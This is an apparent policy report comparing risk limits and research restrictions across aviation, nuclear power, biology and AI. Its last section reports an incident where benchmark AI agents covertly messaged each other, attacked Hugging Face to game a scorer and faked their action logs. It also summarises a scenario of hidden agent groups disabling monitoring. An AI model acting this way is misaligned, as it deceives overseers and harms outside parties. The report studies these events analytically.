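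The one-in-a-billion limit is less strict than it sounds. If all 100 failures were as likely as the limit allows, each aircraft would have about a one-in-3,300 chance of a fatal system failure per year, which is higher than the benchmark for core damage in an American reactor. The FAA intends these numerical limits to supplement engineering judgement. It introduced them in 1982, when aircraft had become too complex for engineers to rely on simple rules about single faults.

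British nuclear regulators limit the risk that plants pose to people living nearby. According to Koessler and colleagues, a member of the public's risk of death from one plant is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year of operation and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between these levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This test balances cost against benefit but favours safety, because British law requires the operator to pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

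These limits protect an individual, and they are the same whether an accident would kill one neighbour or a thousand. Other criteria cover large accidents. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit applies to the chance of any accident of that size, whoever dies in it, whereas the 1-in-10,000 limit applies to the chance that one particular person dies, so the higher figure does not necessarily make it more lenient.

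Dutch planners long used a stricter guideline for hazardous sites. The yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people should be below 1/(1,000 × *N*²), which is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths. An accident with ten times as many deaths therefore had to be a hundred times rarer. Making it ten times rarer would have been enough to keep the expected number of deaths per year the same, so under this guideline one accident with 100 deaths counted as worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each.

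One reason for this extra weight is that a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities. Critics reply that each victim loses just as much in a small accident, and that spending more to prevent rare disasters leaves less to prevent common accidents. Dutch authorities could exceed the line if they justified doing so.

| Standard | Limit | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour | One kind of catastrophic failure |
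| US reactors, staff benchmark | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Severe core damage |
| UK nuclear, upper bound | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | Death of a particular member of the public |
| UK nuclear, lower bound | 1 in 1,000,000 per plant-year | Death of a particular member of the public |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | 1 in 5,000 per year | Accident at one site killing 50 or more |
| Dutch guideline | 1 in 100,000 per year | Accident at one site killing 10 or more |
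| Dutch guideline | 1 in 10,000,000 per year | Accident at one site killing 100 or more |

### How AI companies set their limits

Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. These thresholds determine when a company should add safeguards, but they don't measure how much risk remains afterwards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capability rather than by probability of harm.

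Testers can measure what a model can do more easily than they can estimate how likely it is to cause a disaster, as Koessler and colleagues explain. Aircraft engineers have failure records for pumps and sensors, but nobody has comparable records for a new AI model. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. Stating the figure in advance would make it harder for a company to build a profitable model and only then decide that its risk is acceptable. But a fixed figure would also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to choose the figure.

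Some companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines or other models. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This makes some sense for misuse, because withholding a model may protect nobody if criminals can already download an equally capable one.

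However, marginal risk has a serious weakness as a general standard, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten companies each released a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each could truthfully report that it had added little. An aircraft manufacturer can't defend a dangerous design by showing that a rival's is nearly as bad. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that new safety practices in AI often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it.

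### Are existing rules a good yardstick?

The equal-treatment argument assumes that the rules for other technologies are roughly right. There is much evidence that some are not, including large differences in how much they cost for each life they save. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared about 500 life-saving measures in the United States. The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved, but some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

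In 1996, Tengs and John Graham calculated that the same money could save about 60,000 more American lives each year if it went to the most cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected that many of the most expensive measures in the data had never become rules. A count of deaths also leaves out other benefits of pollution control, such as less illness and healthier rivers. These objections make the estimate of 60,000 doubtful, but they cast much less doubt on the gap between cheap and expensive rules. A government that wants to treat AI "like other industries" would therefore still have to decide which industry's spending on safety to copy.

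Nuclear power is the usual example of excessive caution. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so a safety rule that makes utilities burn coal instead can cause deaths. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Germany's nuclear phase-out had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from pollution. But the phase-out was a policy of closing plants, so the estimate is weak evidence about any particular licensing rule. Regulation is also only part of why reactors became so expensive. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that falling productivity on construction sites was another major cause. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

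Drug regulation has also been criticized as too strict. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them much more effective. More recently, Leah Isakov and colleagues calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug patients should accept. The usual limit in a trial is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they put the best limit at 27.9%, because these patients lose less from trying a useless drug than from missing one that works.

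The FDA has also been too lenient at times. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug five years later after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A stricter agency would have caught more cases like Vioxx, but it would also have delayed more of the drugs that were useful.

Aviation provides the best evidence that strict rules can work. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres found that passengers' risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines and airlines' fear of bad publicity must explain some of the fall, but the effect of some individual rules is easier to see. In the 1970s the FAA made airlines install devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and American airlines had far fewer such crashes afterwards. The FAA's measures were also cheap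 in Tengs's data, at a median of $23,000 per year of life saved.

Computing developed under much lighter rules. Anyone can publish a program without a licence, and American law has protected websites since 1996 from most liability for what their users post. *Why is AI so unregulated*, an essay on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, suggests that AI has benefited from the same habits, because people feel that numbers moving on a computer are harmless and should be free, even when they change the physical world. One reader objected that governments strictly regulate online banking, and thought the newness of AI was a simpler explanation.

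Arkoudas notes in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that governments regulate critical software industry by industry, with separate rules for the programs that control nuclear reactors, for example. The FAA has standards for software on aircraft. Under this approach, a hospital's regulator would check how the hospital uses AI, and nobody would need to approve the AI model itself.

Ball thinks this approach is a large part of why computers and the internet have done so much good. He may be right, though their success does not show how much of that good would have been lost under stricter rules. It is also weak evidence about dangers that arise before anyone uses the product, such as a model breaking out of an AI company's testing environment, where no hospital regulator would be present.

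### An approval agency for AI

Tegmark's proposed agency would sort AI systems into classes, as drug regulators do. A translation program would face few requirements, since the worst likely outcome is embarrassment. A system that could design proteins or DNA would face many more. Companies would have to do much more to quantify the risks of the most capable systems.

Tegmark gives two reasons for putting the burden of proof on the company. The first is that harms such as thalidomide's are hard to foresee, so politicians should not have to explain beforehand how a product will be dangerous. The second is that it would give companies a financial reason to invest in safety. Tegmark estimated that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials. If approval depended on safety evidence, he argues, companies would race to produce it,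 and colleagues would stop seeing safety researchers as people who slow them down. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, also called for FDA-style approval in October 2026.

Ball answers that regulators can't ask anyone to prove a negative. He says the FAA asks a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He doubts that anyone can yet write such statements for an AI model that does thousands of jobs. Tegmark replies that the regulator needs only the overall result, such as how many hours an aircraft flies between failures, and can let the company work out how to achieve it.

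The FAA's guidance combines numerical targets with engineering rules. Neither is easy to apply to AI. Language models have no equivalent of the engineering standards for turbine blades, and there is no reliable way to calculate a model's hours between failures. Carpenter and Ezell see the same difficulty in applying drug regulation to AI. Regulators usually know which harms to look for in a drug, such as liver damage, and can measure how often they occur.

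Ball's other main objection is that approval systems lock in old assumptions. The FDA relies on large trials, which suit a disease that is much the same in every patient. Researchers now know that cancers differ greatly between patients, and no company can run a large trial of a treatment designed for one person. Yet an industry has grown up around such trials, which makes them hard to change. The FDA can be more flexible than Ball suggests, and in 2025 it let doctors give a baby a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. But Ball's point is stronger for AI, where a standard might be out of date within months.

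Ball would let standards emerge from experience. Courts would handle the first harms, companies and experts would gradually agree on good practice, and governments would write it into law, perhaps over a decade or more. Tegmark objects that superintelligence could arrive first. Much of their disagreement is about how large the risk is. When asked, Ball put the chance of an AI takeover or a catastrophe of similar scale without further regulation at about 0.01%, though he later said he had made up the figure on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies are allowed to launch superintelligence without an approval system.

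Ball has changed his mind before when the evidence changed. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, because he was not convinced that the next models could help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons. Then OpenAI released o1, which reasoned through problems step by step and did much better at biology and hacking. He later supported the milder SB 53. He was persuaded by a clear link between a model's abilities and a particular harm, and he says he has not seen such a link for human extinction.

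By June 2026, Dean Ball was arguing in *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the United States had accidentally turned its supposedly voluntary testing programme into a licensing system. AI companies didn't know what they had to prove, and he thought the officials didn't know either, whereas drug companies know what kind of trials the FDA expects. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that a licensing agency would probably punish companies that the government disliked, and secret standards would make that hard to detect.

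Ball also explained that delay is so expensive for AI companies because they earn back a large share of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. Drug companies, by contrast, have patents that last for years. A review as long as the FDA considers normal could therefore take up most of a model's profitable life.

He proposes instead that government-certified private auditors inspect the companies themselves. They would check whether a company follows its own safety plan and how it controls AI systems that do AI research. He argues that private bodies could pay enough to attract experts and adapt faster than an agency. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, had already argued for regulating large developers instead of individual models. This would cover internal use, which a check before release misses.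 Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies the auditors would inspect.

He acknowledges that a company could pass by following a bad plan it wrote itself. He answers that the leading companies are currently the best placed to write good plans, and that auditors would learn enough over a few years to help develop common standards. Until then, the system would be much weaker than drug approval, because a drug company cannot choose how safe its product has to be.

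## When has research itself been restricted, and what happened?

Governments restrict some research long before there is a product to sell. Usually the researcher applies for a permit, shows that the work will be safe, and goes ahead with it. Pauses and bans are much rarer, and most have been in biology.

### Routine permits

American rules for the most dangerous pathogens apply to anyone who has them, whatever the purpose. Stix and colleagues, who compared research rules across several industries, explain that anyone who wants to keep Ebola virus, for example, must first register with the government, which requires submitting plans for security, biosafety and accident response and passing a security check. In 2023, 226 organisations and 8,599 people held registrations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

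The rules for new chemicals are lighter. A company that makes a small quantity for research must review the health data it has and warn anyone who might be exposed, but it needs no approval. It does need approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test-market the chemical with a few potential customers. It must show that the test poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum amount it will make and the maximum number of people it will expose. This stage resembles an AI company's internal use of a new model, except that the AI company needs no approval.

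Pesticide companies need an experimental permit for large field trials, and the EPA can refuse one if the safety data are inadequate. Laboratory tests and most trials on ten acres or less are exempt. The builder of a new aircraft needs a special certificate before the first test flight, and must keep test flights within an agreed area away from dense population. A reactor built only for research needs licences much like a power station's. Stix and colleagues think aircraft and reactors are less similar to AI than pathogens and chemicals are, because aircraft and reactor accidents usually stay local.

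These permits are good precedents for requiring permission before AI research, but weaker precedents for limiting what researchers may find out, because they mostly control how much of a physical thing people may have, where they may use it and who may come near it.

Permit requirements can also make research more expensive. In 2002 Congress tightened the registration rules for research on anthrax and Ebola. Beatrice Dias and colleagues found in 2010 that American scientists had kept publishing, but each paper took roughly two to five times as much grant money as before. Congress had also greatly increased the grants, which probably explains part of the rise.

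### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off. Within two years other scientists had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, and many laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

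In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The signatories had no legal power, but as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, for instance by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They also agreed that a few experiments should wait. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, made these recommendations conditions of its grants.

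The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended allowing them with extra safeguards. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so the halt evidently did no lasting damage.

The federal rules did slow some useful work. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), a history of the race to make human insulin in bacteria, describes how a Harvard team had to fly to a high-security laboratory in Britain in 1978 to work with the human gene. The team discovered there that it had cloned rat insulin by mistake. Genentech, a private company that the NIH guidelines did not legally bind, made human insulin first, using synthetic DNA, and its product went on sale in 1982.

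NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s as the research began to look less dangerous. Some of the evidence came from the kind of experiment that people had feared. In a maximum-security laboratory, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that this almost never caused infection. The result supports Dean Ball's argument that people can't learn whether something is safe without building at least part of it under constraint. However, the scientists were helped by having good reason to trust their laboratory to contain the bacteria, and AI companies can no longer say the same of their testing environments.

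Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had carried out countless experiments since Asilomar without a reported incident. The precautions may have prevented incidents, or the risk may have been small from the start. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

Berg also thought the timing mattered. The scientists of 1974 worked mostly at public institutions and had little money at stake, and he warned that once companies dominate a field, it is too late for such an agreement. Companies have dominated frontier AI for years. OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's six-week delay show that companies can still hold back voluntarily, but neither company has promised to wait until outsiders agree on rules.

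The NIH guidelines have been in place for nearly fifty years, much longer than the pause lasted. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces administrative requirements for low-risk work.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, and the long dispute concerns experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams announced they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could pass between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

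In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day research halt that ended up lasting a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that the US government published new rules for such research a month after the halt ended.

The first government pause began in October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. Francis Collins, then head of NIH, later told the *New York Times* that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had allowed ten to resume.

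In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Its panel examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). Funding agencies decided which projects to send to the panel, so it never reviewed experiments that funders thought harmless.

The best-known argument over the definition is about an NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins of other coronaviruses, and the altered viruses could infect human cells. Critics say the 2014 pause should have stopped the study. Defenders reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the later review applied.

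According to the Congressional Research Service, a broad definition of restricted research covers work that nobody is worried about, while a narrow one has little effect and gives people a reason to describe their work so that it falls outside. Researchers might also move to countries with laxer rules.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 defined dangerous gain-of-function research broadly. It required agencies to suspend this research and write a permanent policy within 120 days. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, NIH announced that it would immediately end funding for such work and gave scientists until the end of June to say whether their grants were affected. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter oversight, cautiously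 supported the order, while other experts feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies.

The permanent policy took more than fourteen months. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects stayed on hold in the meantime, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd main target for a measure meant to prevent pandemics.

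The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published in July 2026, lists seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread more easily or making it resistant to treatment. The government will not fund an experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one of them if the result could also seriously harm society. Reviving an extinct pathogen is on the list, so a project like the 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus would probably not get federal money now.

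Projects that might involve forbidden research go to an independent panel, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. The panel must make sure that a project does not involve forbidden research, and it cannot approve such research however large the benefits. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly involves forbidden research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

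*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new US policy replaces a system built around a limited list of pathogens with one based on the consequences of the research. The newer approach would appeal to AI regulators, because nobody can list the dangerous models in advance, but the response from biologists suggests it might have drawbacks. Lipsitch said that in practice the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology said it would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps to treat disease (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

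Restrictions on pathogen research mostly exempt purely computational work, even when a scientist uses a computer to design a new pathogen. They begin when someone proposes to make it. AI research has no such gap between the design and the dangerous object, because the training run produces the model itself, so a rule that applied only from the physical stage would come too late.

The policy also works almost entirely through federal grants. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Universities that take federal money must report their privately funded dangerous research, and officials are considering how to extend the rules to institutions that don't take it. Nearly all frontier AI research is private, so withholding grants would hardly affect it.

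Nobody can say how many accidents these pauses have prevented, because laboratories report accidents to different bodies or to nobody, and no single agency collects the records. The harm to science is almost as uncertain. Supporters of the banned experiments say that only these can prove that a virus could become pandemic. Critics say that safer methods would teach as much, in which case a ban would sacrifice little knowledge.

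### Nuclear secrets

Nuclear physicists started by censoring themselves. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who had realised that a chain reaction could power a bomb, asked colleagues to keep their results private. A French team published anyway. By 1940 American physicists had set up a committee to hold back sensitive papers, including the finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists ruled graphite out after a flawed measurement and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German programme.

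Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, US law has required secrecy for information about designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them, unless the government has declassified it. The duty applies even to a private scientist who works the information out alone, so lawyers call such information "born secret". In 2001 the government classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that Silex, an Australian company, had developed with private money.

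The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came closer than any restriction in biology to controlling a whole branch of knowledge. At first it also gave the government a monopoly on fissile material. Congress loosened the Act in 1954 so that companies could build power reactors under licence, and officials released much of the information the companies needed.

Secrecy preserved the American monopoly on nuclear weapons for less time than many in Washington had hoped. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the American project. The 1946 Act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with Britain, which had helped to develop the first bomb, but Britain tested its own in 1952. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, probably more because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to obtain than because of secrecy.

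The Act did not stop weapons research, which the government continued at enormous expense. A similar law for AI would leave one approved group building the most powerful systems out of public view, which is the monopoly Ball worries about. It also would not protect against an accident in that group's laboratory.

### Cloning, embryos and inherited genes

Lawmakers have usually regulated human reproductive technology by banning a particular outcome and licensing the research that leads to it. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans and asked private laboratories to hold off on it. Congress never passed a ban. Most members opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to clone embryos for research.

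In 2001 the British Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, but scientists could still apply for a licence to study cloned embryos in the laboratory. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. The bans may be only part of the reason, since cloning often fails in animals and few people want to clone a human.

British law has also forbidden scientists since 1990 to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. For a quarter of a century this barely affected research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams got close and stopped because of the rule. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the 14-day limit from its guidelines, though it remains law in Britain. The limit was easy to accept while nobody could reach it, and scientists began to contest it soon after it started to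 affect their work. A cap on AI training that today's companies have already passed would restrict research from the start.

The United States has also used funding to restrict embryo research. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and in 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. California's voters responded in 2004 by approving $3 billion for stem cell research in the state.

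Changing the genes that a child will pass on has met wider opposition. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. None of the 96 expressly allowed it. Some countries still permit editing embryos in laboratory research, and Britain licensed a team to do so in 2016.

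In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, but the authorities learned of the experiment too late to stop it. A court sent him to prison for three years. The ban failed to protect those children, though it has probably deterred other scientists. If AI companies broke a ban on building superintelligence, a prison sentence afterwards might do much less good.

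### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, and nobody has created one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, so they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. Several of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought the first one was at least a decade away. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these may make good drugs.

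The government's July 2026 policy classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so it bars federal funding for that work. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet banned mirror life by law, and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it now.

Mirror life is the best biological precedent for a ban on superintelligence. In both cases, the evidence of danger is mostly theoretical, the thing does not yet exist, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. Scientists asked for restraint on mirror life before any disaster had happened. But society would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, which have few known uses and which no company depends on selling. Someone could support that restriction and still oppose a ban on superintelligence, because superintelligence might cure diseases.

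### What follows for AI

| Restriction | Who decided | What it stopped | How long | Route to permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Scientists | Certain gene-splicing experiments | About seven months for most | Safety rules agreed at Asilomar |
| Bird flu halt, 2012 | Flu researchers | Experiments on how H5N1 spreads in mammals | One year | New government rules |
| Funding pause, 2014 | White House | Work to enhance flu, SARS and MERS viruses | Three years | Exceptions, later a review panel |
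| Gain-of-function order, 2025, and policy, 2026 | White House | Federal funding for seven dangerous outcomes | Since May 2025 | Review of borderline projects only |
| Nuclear secrecy | Congress | Sharing of weapons information | Since 1946 | Security clearance or licence |
| Cloned babies | National governments | Pregnancies with cloned embryos | No end date | None, though Britain licenses laboratory work |
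| Heritable gene editing | National governments | Pregnancies with edited embryos | No end date | Mostly none, though some countries allow laboratory work |
| Mirror life | Scientists, then the White House | Creation of mirror organisms | Since December 2024 | None until there is strong evidence of safety |

American governments of both parties have restricted research, sometimes before anyone was hurt, so ITIF's objection that a ban on superintelligence would break with a tradition of free inquiry is too sweeping. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biology because the worst accident in each could kill thousands of people in a short time. If that is right, treating frontier AI like those fields supports at least some rules on research.

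Several writers have compared AI with gain-of-function research. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, likens the warnings about superintelligence to the concerns about pandemic pathogens, and asks whether "the prophecies of doom" are overblown. He describes AI as a dual-use technology, which might cure diseases or help someone attack computer systems. The resemblance suggests that the argument over AI may last a long time, since biologists have argued about gain-of-function research for fifteen years and still lack the data to settle it. It doesn't show whether either set of warnings is correct.

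The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) compares AI companies with her own field to embarrass them. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, she writes that institutions and several levels of government regulate virology, and that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* instead treats virology's oversight as a failure that AI should avoid. Rasmussen is right that virologists face more rules than AI researchers do. But the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the United States has no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties. The registration scheme for the most dangerous pathogens is a partial exception. Regulating AI research like virology would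 therefore be milder than many campaigners assume.

The main objection to using these precedents to justify a cap on AI is that they were all narrower. Each restricted work on a specific hazard and left related research alone. Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause on two kinds of experiment and never proposed stopping molecular biology. The 2014 pause affected 14 institutions. A cap on the computing power used in training would stop a model that might help with a biological weapon, along with that model's uses in chemistry, translation and mathematics.

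Defenders of a cap can reply that it would bind few people, since only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs and everyone else could carry on with smaller models. This argument has some force, but besides the researchers who would have to stop, a cap would affect the far larger number of people who would have used their results. Defenders can also argue that a narrower rule may be impossible, because dangerous and useful abilities grow together in a general-purpose model. That is a good reason to think a broad rule may be necessary, but the benefits lost under it would be just as large.

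Some proposals fit the precedents much better than others. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use resemble the permits for pathogens and experimental aircraft. Amodei's speed limits on AI systems that do AI research target a specific activity and a specific danger, as the Asilomar scientists' restrictions did. MIRI's treaty would go further than any of the biological cases, because it would forbid some work on better algorithms as well as large training runs. Its closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, but even that law let the government's own scientists continue their research.

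Advance notice of a restriction can also give researchers a reason to rush. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, became the last person known to die of smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the laboratory's staff knew it would have to close and were rushing to finish their research. Investigators never established how she caught the virus, so the haste may not have been to blame. But if Congress announced a cap on AI training long in advance, companies would have a similar reason to hurry, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

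## How strong is the evidence that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far, so the evidence that one could is indirect. The strongest evidence is the record of what models have already done, but that record is hard to turn into a probability of catastrophe. Experts' estimates range from well under 1% to more than 90%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. Some exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

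*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

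The agents already had a method for producing the hidden strings. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the strings, and most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

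Some agents also worked on faking the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, all of them small tests. These entries were meant to deceive the scorer, but people use the same records to find out what an agent has done.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. An alarm on 19 July led the company to discover the attack, about a week after the worst of it.

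Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks the incident shows nothing about machines with their own goals. He pointed out in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion just after the news broke, that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told a program to hack. In his account, the program then finished its task and reported the results. The investigation a month later makes his account harder to believe. Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside their task and attacked it anyway, and some risked failing their own exercise in order to gather information for the group. Kaplan was right, though, that the agents were trying to get a test score. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

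Cotra was much more alarmed. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she judged the attack to be more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had known about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. Such a group might recruit newer models, disable the monitoring and gradually take control of the company's research. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

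The first step in Cotra's scenario goes only a little beyond what happened in July. The later steps would require the company to miss the problem for much longer than OpenAI did, while handing over more and more of its work. She replies that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, and that a future group could try much harder.

The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Before this incident, however, METR had documented dozens of cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most did far less damage than the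 July incident, and nobody can yet estimate how often one as bad or worse will occur.

### How fast abilities are growing

METR tracks progress by models' time horizons. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

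The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

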